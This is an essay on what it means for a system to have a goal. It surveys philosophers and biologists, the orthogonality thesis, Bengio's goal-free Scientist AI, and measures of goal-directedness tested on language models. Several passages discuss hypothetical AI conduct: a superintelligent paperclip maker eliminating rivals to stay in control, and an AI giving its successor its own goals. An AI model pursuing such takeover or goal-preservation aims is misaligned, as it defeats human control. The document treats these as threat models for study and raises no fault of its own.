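In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined purpose in a way that applies to both machines and animals. An object behaves purposefully if we can interpret its behaviour as directed towards a final condition. In the clearest cases, how far the object still is from that condition controls what it does next. By this definition, a torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose of its own, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final condition. A gun does not have one either, because someone can fire it at random.

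They supported the comparison with a medical example. Some people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, cannot carry a glass of water to their mouth. The hand swings further and further off course until the water spills. A light-seeking machine that overcorrects each error swings off course in much the same way.

Rosenblueth and colleagues then rank purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to and predicts nothing. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. On this account, a system needs no minimum level of intelligence to have a purpose, but it does need some for the more demanding purposes.

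The definition works less well when the thing sought does not exist. If someone searches a house for a will that nobody ever wrote, no signal from the will can guide the search. The searcher may compare the contents of each drawer with an idea of the will, but that explanation relies on a representation of the goal, which the torpedo does not need.

### Direction from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea has more recently defended Nagel's two marks of goal-directedness. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) calls recovery from disturbances *persistence*, and success from different starting points *plasticity*. *Upper-directed systems* (McShea, 2012) argues that everything with these marks has the same organisation, in which something moves inside a larger structure that directs it. His examples include thermostats, torpedoes, growing embryos, people and evolution.

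For *E. coli*, the larger structure is the chemical gradient. The gradient surrounds the cell wherever it strays, so the cell can get back on course without any idea of where it is heading. This helps explain how a creature with hardly any intelligence can behave so persistently. Part of the explanation must lie inside the cell, though, because a dead bacterium in the same gradient does not follow it.

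The philosopher Fulda gives the organism a larger role. He thinks bacteria are too adaptable to be mere machines, but cannot respond to reasons in the open-ended way that thinking creatures can. He considers them agents because they can respond to *affordances*, the opportunities for action in their surroundings, and this does not require cognition.

A report on biological agency from the John Templeton Foundation (2023) asks why we should refuse to see purpose in simple organisms when we accept it in ourselves. One answer is that we lack the same evidence for simple organisms. People stop working for a reward they no longer value, as do rats that have not formed a habit, but nobody has shown this in bacteria.

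### Treating something as if it had goals

We can predict what an alarm clock will do by using physics or by assuming that it will work as designed. We normally predict what people will do by taking what Dennett calls the *intentional stance*. We treat the person as rational, work out what they ought to believe and want given their situation, and predict that they will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail in this way really does have beliefs and desires, with no further requirement.

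The stance works, at least a little, on many things. We can say that a clam keeps its shell shut because it "believes" there is danger, until something "convinces" it that the danger has passed. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets "tricked" into taking a worse one, and that the way to protect a water pump was to provide a better path.

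One worry is that this makes having a mind depend on who is looking. Robert Nozick imagined Martians so clever that they could predict us with physics alone, as an engineer can predict a thermostat, which seems to imply that we would have no beliefs from their point of view. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares, but they would not understand what had happened unless they also saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Whether the stance works is therefore not up to the observer, who chooses only whether to take it.

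Dennett does think that people and thermostats are very different. He imagines improving a thermostat bit by bit, giving it an eye that can see people shivering, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to connect the same system to a water tank or a train instead, until its inner states could hardly be about anything except heating this room. Beliefs and desires develop gradually, along with the intelligence needed to have them.

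We can predict a worm's behaviour equally well by supposing that it values two foods and weighs what it must give up to get each, or that it bends towards the better smell. Bennett would drop the first description because the second is available. Dennett would keep both, but would say that the first tells us very little about a worm. Researchers have since built numerical measures of goal-directedness on Dennett's idea.

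### Goals of different sizes

The developmental biologist Michael Levin thinks we should ask how large a system's goals are, not whether it has any. He compares systems by how much space and time their goals can cover. A bacterium's goals concern the chemicals just around it and the next few moments. A dog's goals extend further, though not to next year, and a person can care about what happens on another continent after their own death.

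Levin applies this to groups of cells inside a body. His laboratory scrambled the faces of tadpoles so that the eyes and jaws started in the wrong places. Many organs moved along unusual paths and stopped roughly where they belonged, producing fairly normal frogs. He regards this as a group of cells pursuing a goal that no single cell could have.

On its own, the tadpole experiment shows only a regulated end state, but Levin's flatworm experiments suggest something close to a represented goal. A flatworm can regrow a missing head or tail, and the researchers got some worms to grow two heads by briefly altering the electrical signals between their cells. Other treated worms looked normal but sometimes grew a second head when cut again later, even though their genes had not changed. These worms seem to have stored a body plan that differed from the body they had. Levin thinks this plan is stored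 in the electrical state of ordinary tissue.

He also uses William James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same end by different means. The flatworm's tissue is intelligent by that definition, but it may have a stored goal and almost no ability to predict or plan.

### Why paramecia might not represent anything

A paramecium is a single-celled organism that swims by beating tiny hairs. Jerry Fodor thought that mental representations explain human behaviour. He faced the objection that he would have to attribute them to paramecia too, and eventually to paper clips. He replied in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986). Silvers (1989) summarises the reply in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*.

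Fodor distinguishes two kinds of property that a creature might respond to. Some, such as brightness, appear in scientific laws, and a simple detector can respond to them directly. Others, such as being a crumpled shirt, appear in no scientific law, so a creature that can pick out crumpled shirts must be working from other properties it detects. Fodor thinks this takes representation. A paramecium responds only to properties that appear in laws, so we do not need representations to explain its behavior.

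Silvers concludes that counterexamples make the argument inconclusive. One difficulty is that a vending machine picks out pound coins by checking their size, weight and metal, even though no law of nature is about being a pound coin. If that is not representation, a person's recognition of a crumpled shirt might not be either, because it might rely on a longer list of the same sort of checks.

It is also hard to say which side of Fodor's line the worm falls on. Katzen and colleagues raised some worms on one food and some on another, then gave each worm either the food it was raised on or the other one. Worms pumped more slowly in whichever food was new to them. Unfamiliarity is not a chemical property, since the same bacteria are familiar to one worm and new to another. But experience may have changed how strongly each worm's neurons respond to each smell, in which case the worm is still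 responding to chemicals. Fodor's line probably excludes the bacterium and the thermostat, but it does not establish how much more intelligent a creature has to be to cross it.

### Action without representation

In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) takes a position between Fodor's and the permissive ones. He agrees with Fodor that very simple organisms represent nothing, but he thinks they still act. When a paramecium swims, the whole organism moves in a coordinated way that serves its needs, and the movement comes from the paramecium itself. Burge therefore counts swimming as an action, unlike drifting in a current, which happens to the paramecium, or digestion, which only goes on inside it.

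For Burge, representation begins with perception, which requires some way to separate how things are from how they affect the senses. As a friend walks away, the image in your eye shrinks, but you don't see your friend shrinking. The bacteria that Macnab and Koshland studied apparently could not make even a basic distinction of this kind. They responded the same way whether the concentration of a chemical rose because they had swum somewhere better or because someone had added more of it everywhere.

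*E. coli* is a less clear case of action in Burge's sense than a paramecium, because it changes direction at random and never turns towards anything. It probably still qualifies, because its swimming moves the whole cell and helps to feed it. The thermostat does not qualify, because it has no needs of its own for its behaviour to serve. An advantage of Burge's view is that we can say a bacterium acts without having to attribute mental states to it.

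### Do rivers and stones have goals too?

Rain that falls almost anywhere on a hillside ends up in the river at the bottom, and if a boulder blocks the stream, the water flows around it. This looks like plasticity and persistence. If these are enough for having a goal, the permissive accounts seem to make the word "goal" meaningless.

Some of their supporters openly include inanimate objects. Aeon's *A new field theory reveals the hidden forces that guide us* advertises that the theory "even explains falling rocks". McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, argues more carefully that goal-directed behaviour appears when a thing is partly free to wander and partly directed by something larger. A falling stone has hardly any freedom, so it barely qualifies. But river water eddies and wanders a good deal on its way down, so this reply may not exclude it.

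Rosenblueth and colleagues have a stricter rule. Only an object that supplies the energy for its own movement can behave purposefully, which excludes rivers and stones because gravity moves them. Unfortunately, the researchers also classify a bird's soaring as passive because the air supplies the energy, so a vulture gliding down to a carcass would have no purpose.

Dennett considers treating a lectern as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. The stance lets us predict that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that and made up the belief and desire to fit, so the lectern is not a believer. The same goes for a stone. A river is more like the lightning, because saying that it wants something is slightly useful to someone who doesn't know the physics.

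A better way to exclude the river is to ask what controls the movement. *E. coli* mutants that cannot make the tumbling signal still swim, but they no longer climb gradients. So the bacterium has a part that responds to its surroundings and controls where it ends up, and we can remove that part without stopping the bacterium from moving. The thermostat has such a part in its switch, and the vulture has one in its eyes and brain, but the river and the marble in the bowl have none. This rule keeps the idea of feedback and drops the one about energy, and it requires a mechanism but not intelligence.

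### Which sense of "goal" does each system satisfy?

None of these accounts sorts goals into regulated end states, represented goals and wants. The table gives the strongest of the three that each seems to allow.

| Account | Thermostat | *E. coli* | *C. elegans* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues | Regulated end state | Regulated end state | Regulated end state |
| McShea | Regulated end state | Regulated end state | Regulated end state |
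| Dennett | Want, in a barely meaningful sense | Want, in a very thin sense | Want, in a thin sense |
| Levin | Represented goal of the smallest size, if it stores a target | Probably a very small represented goal | A somewhat larger represented goal |
| Fodor | Regulated end state | Regulated end state | Probably only a regulated end state |
| Burge | Regulated end state, without action | Regulated end state, probably reached by action | Regulated end state, reached by action |

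Only Dennett allows that any of the three wants something, because he treats wanting as a matter of degree. The more serious disagreement is about represented goals. An experiment could help settle it for the worm. Researchers could teach worms that a certain salt signals a certain food, make that food harmful while no salt is present, and then test whether the worms still go to the salt. If they stayed away, turning towards a better smell would no longer explain their behaviour.

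We already know most of the mechanism in both *E. coli* and a digital thermostat. The bacterium's chemical memory stores only the recent past and no target. The thermostat stores a target temperature, so it comes closer to representing a goal, although the bacterium finds its own food in places it has never been.

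## If goals need intelligence, can any goal still be combined with any level of intelligence?

A bacterium cannot aim to win at chess, because nothing in it could represent a chessboard. So some goals require more than the lowest levels of intelligence. This seems to conflict with the orthogonality thesis, a common premise in arguments about the dangers of advanced AI.

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". An AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible, and still be brilliant at it. Each point on the graph stands for a logically possible agent, though not necessarily one that anybody could easily build.

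He allows three exceptions. First, complex motivations require memory. Second, having any motivations at all may require some processing power. Third, an intelligent mind that can modify itself might not stay intelligent for long if it urgently wants to be stupid.

Bostrom calls these constraints weak, probably because he uses the thesis to ask what a superintelligent machine might aim at, and such a machine would hardly be short of memory. The first two constraints mostly affect systems with little intelligence, and the third affects only a few strange goals.

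The thesis also doesn't depend on agents having desires. Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone would explain why becoming more intelligent need not change an agent's goals, but Bostrom says the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, and still be able to direct it at any goal they chose. So even if having desires requires a great deal of intelligence, the thesis could hold for systems that have none.

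### What each kind of minimum rules out

Suppose intelligence increases from left to right on Bostrom's graph. Goals have no natural order, so we can arrange them vertically by how much a system has to store to have them, with the simplest at the bottom. The first three claims in the table are versions of the threshold claim, and the last is a different one that people often confuse with them.

| Claim | Part of the graph it removes |
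|---|---|
| Below some level of intelligence, nothing has any goal | A vertical strip on the left, from top to bottom |
| Particular goals need a minimum level of intelligence | A wedge at the upper left, where the goals are too complicated for the agents |
| More intelligence brings more goals, or steadier ones | Nothing, though agents further to the right may keep to their goals better |
| High intelligence rules out some goals | Part of the right-hand side, probably including the paperclip maker at the bottom |

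People who worry about advanced AI are concerned with the right-hand side, where intelligence is high. A superintelligent paperclip maker would still be possible even if the strip and the wedge were both missing.

### A controller with 256 possible designs

A small example shows why the wedge exists. Each second, a device by a shop door detects whether a customer is coming in, then either rings a bell or stays silent. Its only memory is its internal state, which is either A or B and always starts as A.

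A design specifies what the device does in four situations: a customer in state A, nobody in state A, a customer in state B, and nobody in state B. Each situation allows two actions and two next states, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 options for each, and 4⁴ = 256 possible designs.

Many of these designs behave identically. For instance, if the device never leaves state A, its instructions for state B make no difference. Together, the designs produce 148 distinct behaviors.

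One of the 256 designs rings for every second customer:

1. In state A, if a customer comes in, stay silent and switch to B.
2. In state B, if a customer comes in, ring and switch back to A.
3. If nobody comes in, stay silent and keep the same state.

No two-state device can ring for every third customer, because it would have to distinguish whether zero, one or two customers have arrived since it last rang. With only two states, it must be in the same state in at least two of these cases, so from then on it behaves the same way in those cases.

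Most complicated patterns are impossible for the same reason. The device can have 2 possible histories of observations after one second, 4 after two and 8 after three, which makes 14 in total. A pattern specifies whether the device rings or stays silent after each history, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns, and the device can produce at most 148 of them. For each of the others, we could invent a goal that requires it.

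Simple goals are unaffected. A device with one state can ring for every customer, because this takes no memory. Adding memory doesn't make a simple goal impossible either. A three-state device has 6⁶ = 46,656 possible designs, some of which ring for every third customer. But every two-state design still works, because the device can leave its third state unused.

The example shows what the device can do, but not whether it has a goal in any interesting sense. Representing a goal would need additional memory. Memory is also only one ingredient of intelligence, and adding a third state that the device never uses doesn't make it more intelligent. The example therefore proves that a system can be too small for a complicated goal, but not that a very intelligent system can have a simple one.

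A goal's complexity also depends on what the agent already understands. "Get a job" is a short phrase, but *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* points out that a nematode worm has no concept of a job, so it cannot have that goal. According to the post, this refutes the orthogonality thesis outright. One reader replied that the strong form of the thesis already accounts for goals that are hard to compute, and that difficult concepts should count as part of that difficulty.

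The post adds that even a superintelligence would have some goals it could not represent. Any agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to simplify the world, and some concepts will be too large to fit in its model. If this is right, the wedge narrows towards the right of the graph but never disappears.

### Are the constraints weak or strong?

Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, objects that innumerable purposes are beyond any given agent's capacity, which hardly seems like a weak constraint. He also thinks Bostrom's third exception covers far more than a desire to be stupid, because an agent whose purpose undermines the agent itself, even indirectly, cannot go on as it is. For example, an agent that set out to destroy its surroundings might not remain intelligent for long.

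The constraint is stronger for some agents than for others. It almost entirely determines what the bell-ringing device could aim at, but it limits a superintelligent machine very little, because most of the goals that people worry about would be easy for such a machine to store. Counting the excluded goals wouldn't show this difference, since innumerable goals are beyond the device's abilities, and the same is true for us.

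In *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, Cannon (2015) proposes that a simple intelligence can have only simple goals, while a complex one can have simple or complex goals. He adds that some simple goals may be unavailable to some complex minds. A human, for example, may be unable to have some of the goals that suit a butterfly. But he still thinks it would be careless to assume that a superintelligence would have goals compatible with ours. He and Bostrom mostly disagree about whether "orthogonality" is a good name for the thesis once these exceptions are allowed.

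### Systems too simple to be agents

If someone objects that nothing below some level of intelligence has goals, Bostrom can reply that his thesis is about possible *agents*. A system with no goals is not an agent, so it cannot be a counterexample. Similarly, someone who has never learned the rules of chess is not a counterexample to the claim that any two chess players could play each other.

This reply is fair, but it narrows "any level of intelligence" to any level at which there are agents. If being an agent requires wants, and Davidson is right that wants require language, the thesis applies to no animals except humans. It applies much more widely if a honeybee's abilities are enough for agency.

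The reply doesn't work against the claim that particular goals require a minimum level of intelligence. If we count the device at the shop door as an agent because it rings for every second customer, then it is an agent that cannot have the goal of ringing for every third customer. Bostrom has to treat this as one of his exceptions.

We should also be careful about defending a claim by excluding counterexamples. Someone who believes that intelligence leads to kindness could say that a brilliant but ruthless machine would not be *truly* intelligent. Yudkowsky replies in *Orthogonality Thesis* that redefining intelligence would not change what the machine could do.

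Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, also stresses that the thesis requires only one possible agent for each combination of goal and level of intelligence. Some designs suit some goals badly. For example, a theoretical agent called AIXI-tl can care only about what reaches its senses, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make it care about creating huge diamonds in the outside world. But an equally intelligent agent with a different design might still care about diamonds.

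Animal experiments therefore can't easily refute the thesis. Even if the mud wasp *Paralastor* cannot have the goal of keeping parasites out of her nest, some other creature or machine of the same intelligence might. To show that a goal is impossible at some level of intelligence, we would have to rule out every design at that level, as we can for a device with only 256 possible designs.

### Does high intelligence rule out simple goals?

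Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, accepts in *General purpose intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient. An agent that started with this goal would not stay intelligent, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. Armstrong sets such goals aside, along with goals too complicated to use.

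Armstrong also drops the part of Bostrom's claim about agents with low intelligence. He says that since we can always make an agent stupider, the interesting claim is that *highly intelligent* agents could have more or less any final goal. Someone who believes that goals require a minimum level of intelligence might object that an agent made stupid enough will lose its goal. Armstrong can concede this because none of his later arguments depend on what happens to stupid agents.

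One of his arguments starts from AIXI, an ideal agent that would be better than any other at earning reward. Its method is the same whatever we reward it for, so we could give it any goal we can measure. AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody could build it. But Armstrong asks us to imagine an agent like it designing a smaller machine that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. Anyone who denies that a highly intelligent paperclip maker is possible would have to say that even this agent could not design one.

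Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no particular trouble working out how to make a lot of them. We would do science if it helped, and we would still eat so that we could keep working. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, so it could apparently answer them just as intelligently.

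Armstrong also considers the view that all superintelligent machines would end up with the same few goals. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. It would also be odd if nobody could deliberately avoid this convergence. An AI designing its own successor would have a reason to give it the same goals, because a successor with different goals would make the AI less likely to achieve its own.

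These arguments are about which machines could exist, and Armstrong admits that they do not prove the thesis for machines we could build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more modest version of the thesis, that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Even this version is enough to justify a warning, and it would still hold if having goals required a minimum level of intelligence.

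### The argument from selection pressure

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from 2026, raises a more recent objection about which machines are likely to last. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality, but argues that we should not expect a machine that keeps improving itself to stay devoted to a simple goal it happened to pick up in training.

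The main argument is that such devotion handicaps the machine. As its understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It must also reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, while competing with rivals that value intelligence for its own sake. Over time, according to the essay, those rivals should tend to win.

The essay also draws on human history. Evolution gave our ancestors an urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants now map the faint radiation left over from the early universe. If intelligence changed our goals this much, the essay argues, we should not expect a far more intelligent machine to keep its original goals.

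One reply is that the orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, not which ones competition would produce. Some goals are certainly more likely than others to arise and survive in a competitive world, but all of them could still be possible. The essay already addresses this reply by separating the logical claim about what is possible from the empirical claim about what is likely, and it attacks only the second.

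Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is easier to challenge. It holds that an agent pursuing a goal faces no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. Yudkowsky accepts that if agents had special trouble holding on to some goals, this would count against the thesis. If simple goals really are harder to preserve as understanding grows, the essay identifies such a problem. But "intelligence" is hardly a more precise idea than "paperclip", so an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake might have to keep reinterpreting its goal too.

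Valuing intelligence as a means also may not be a disadvantage. A clever paperclip maker would study physics for as long as this led to more paperclips. If we can see that a more curious agent would do better, the paperclip maker should be able to see this too and act more curious. The essay replies that acting curious when it is useful may not be enough to keep an agent's motives intact through many surprises and self-modifications. Nobody has yet observed a competition long enough to settle this.

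One commenter doubts that selection favours intelligence. Ants are very successful because they are well suited to their surroundings, and simple programs that needed few resources to copy themselves might similarly outcompete a few very clever ones. The essay's author answers that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This answer is right about ants but has not held so far for bacteria, which have survived everything we have done to them.

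The most serious difficulty for the essay is that a machine with a simple goal might need to win only once, because if it eliminated its rivals early, no one would be left to outcompete it. The essay calls this the real crux and concedes it is possible, but argues that staying in control would itself take ever more intelligence. But a machine could keep getting more intelligent to protect its paperclips.

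*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to separating intelligence from values. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence has values built into it. This is probably a good description of how animals became intelligent. But people used their evolved brains to invent contraception, so an ability that evolved to serve one goal can later serve another.

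These objections concern whether an agent's goals change as it becomes more intelligent, not whether having a goal requires a minimum level of intelligence. They could succeed even if thermostats had goals.

### Intelligence without goals

Even if having goals requires a minimum level of intelligence, it does not follow that every system above that level has them. Playing the violin may require hearing, but most people who can hear do not play it. Bostrom's graph cannot represent a capable system without goals, because every point on it pairs a level of intelligence with a goal.

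The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build such a system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts, each of which comes in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A completely paralysed person may have none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness is a tendency to prefer one outcome to another when everything else is equal.

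By this definition, a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs as accurately as its evidence allows has no goal. It would have a preference if its designers made it treat mistakes about cats as twice as bad as mistakes about dogs.

The proposed system, called Scientist AI, has two parts. One produces theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. If someone asks whether a drug will cure a disease, the system should report a probability without having a preference about whether the drug works. It could predict what a liar or schemer would do, just as a biologist can predict what a wasp will do.

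Whether this system is intelligent depends on the definition. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so a system with no goals could show it only by pursuing someone else's. If intelligence includes skill at prediction, a good enough Scientist AI would be highly intelligent.

Keeping goals out of the system is difficult because a prediction can affect what it predicts, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. If several forecasts would each come true once the system announced them, it could in effect choose which one came true. The 2025 proposal is therefore to train the system on a fixed set of data, with no feedback from the world, and to ask it what would happen if its answer had no influence.

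*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm on purpose, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns should be very rare among possible predictors, and nothing should push the predictor towards them, because the training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world.

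The proof depends on assumptions about how rare dangerous predictors are and how training works. It does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The design also needs a way to separate facts from what people merely claim, and the paper lists the requirements for this step but gives no finished method. The argument makes intelligence without goals more plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it works in a highly capable system.

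A sceptic may doubt that a system could be very capable without goals, since it would have to run experiments, use tools and adapt to what it found. In the 2026 design, separate software does these things, and the predictor checks its actions for danger. This only partly answers the sceptic, because even if the predictor has no goals, the predictor and the software together could well have some.

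It would be easy to give a goal to a system that combines a predictor with a program that chooses between plans. Suppose the predictor estimates that plan A would produce 10 paperclips and plan B would produce 50. A program that picks the plan with the highest number picks B, and one that picks the lowest picks A. A charity could use the same predictor to choose plans by asking it about lives saved instead of paperclips. The choosing program can be very simple, because all the intelligence is in the predictor.

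Armstrong uses this idea to argue for his version of the orthogonality thesis. If we could build a machine that accurately answered questions about the consequences of actions, we could attach it to a less intelligent system with almost any goal, and the pair would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could similarly turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it. So if they succeed in building great intelligence without a goal, they will also have made it much easier to combine great intelligence with any goal someone chooses.

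## How can one tell whether an AI system has a goal?

Bengio and his colleagues hope to build an intelligent predictor that has no goals, and they will need a way to check that it has none. Asking the system is not enough, because a language model can write "I only want to help" simply because its training made that sentence likely. Asking is also not enough for an AI agent given a task, since the agent may be pursuing something else, or nothing in particular.

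### Predicting a system's choices

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. It measures how strongly a system is directed at a goal by how much better than chance we can predict the system's choices if we assume it optimises that goal.

Their example is a mouse that finds cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and then moves one way or the other. The calculation has four steps:

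1. Give each result a value u, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Imagine a range of choosers, each of which picks an action with a probability proportional to e^(βu). A chooser with β = 0 picks at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably a chooser picks the better action.
3. Find the chooser that best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this chooser gives to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the same figure for random guessing.

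With n actions to choose from, and E standing for the average over the mouse's choices, the formula for a single decision is:

score = max over β of E[ln p_β(action) − ln(1/n)]

If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best chooser has an infinitely high β and predicts every move with probability 1. The score is ln 1 − ln(1/2) = ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best chooser matches that rate with β = ln 2. The score is then (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln(1/2) = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because β can be negative and consistent avoidance is unlikely to be an accident.

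This formula does not depend on how a system makes its choices. A thermostat that always turns the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm chooses perfectly between two actions, so it scores 0.69 per choice. A robot that makes the same choices by simulating the next hour's weather gets the same score. The measure therefore sets no minimum level of intelligence. It can detect a regulated end state, but it can't show whether anything in the system represents that state.

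The scores for separate decisions add up, so ten perfect choices between two actions score 6.9. A thermostat that makes many decisions can therefore outscore a planner that makes one excellent decision. The score is best understood as the amount of evidence that a system is not acting at random, and it is useful mainly for comparing systems that face the same decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a small grid towards a goal square while a wind pushes it towards a cliff. The score fell when the agent chose at random more often. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, even though the agent still behaved perfectly. A larger goal can be reached in more ways, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. But when the team had a computer search for the goal that best explained the behaviour,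 the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to have only those as its goal.

The result also depends on which goal we test for. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score for the "goal" of doing that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If a system pursues a goal that nobody has thought to test for, its score may be misleadingly low. A goal that fits a system's behaviour in familiar situations may not fit it in new ones, which is a reason to test the system in new situations too.

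### Changing what the system's actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. Under this definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't trying to stop the water, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

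They also use a mouse, but this one is standing on ice. It has a 75 per cent chance of ending up on the side it chooses and a 25 per cent chance of slipping to the other. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, while choosing left gives it only 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, choosing left gives it the 0.70 chance. If the mouse switches to the left once it has discovered this, it was going right because that usually led to the cheese.

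Reversing the ice closely resembles Hershberger's experiment, in which chicks had to walk away from their food to reach it. An experimenter could also move the cheese to the left, which slightly resembles outcome devaluation because it changes which side is worth reaching. But a devaluation test is designed to prevent new learning, whereas Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn for as many rounds as it needs and then look at its behaviour. Even a model-free program would pass, as long as it was still learning. The adaptation test therefore excludes rocks but may not exclude systems that act from habit.

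It excludes the thermostat on its own. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat most programs that learn from rewards the same way. Once training has stopped, the program keeps doing what it learned even if the controls are reversed, but training with reversed controls would have produced a different program. They think simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them. The mud wasp that drove her funnel into the ground could be a biological example, with natural selection as the maker.

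Language models are hard to classify under this scheme. Their designers usually stop changing them after training, but if a user tells a capable model that left and right have been swapped, it will often adapt without retraining.

### Able to do better

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Otto, who could dial Anna's number but never did, had the second problem. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two in AI. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as:

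goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model should average 18 if it makes full use of its ability to measure blocks. If its towers average 17, it scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. The score is designed to leave out intelligence, so a model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its ability allows.

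The blocks in the experiment were simulated, and each was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically wrong by about a tenth of the block's height, so it needed several readings to be confident. The researchers first asked each model just to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how well it would choose blocks for a tower if it made errors of the same size. They used the same approach for three other tasks:

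- Dividing blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, without having to build them.
- Planning such towers and then building them, while a fifth of the model's actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it.
- Doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not fully use their abilities, even on tasks with at most five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest but still seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them.

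The score did not depend only on skill. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were almost perfect at building towers to order, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they got lower scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly when the researchers made a half-built tower collapse and watched whether the model started again. These similar rankings suggest that the score measures a fairly general trait.

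Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it still performed well below what its abilities should have allowed.

Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A model trained this way could score low and still be strongly directed at a goal other than the one in the prompt. The method also assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks; otherwise, the researchers would underestimate what it can do. A low score also does not show whether a model makes the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. All eight models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about today's systems.

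Later work has tested whether a model keeps pursuing its goal despite distractions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades how well a system forms a stable goal and resists attempts to redirect it. At level 0, the system only reacts. At level 1, it can restate its goal but is easy to divert, and at level 2 it keeps the goal for a short time or within a single conversation. A thermostat is hard to divert, but it would presumably be at level 0 because it only reacts.

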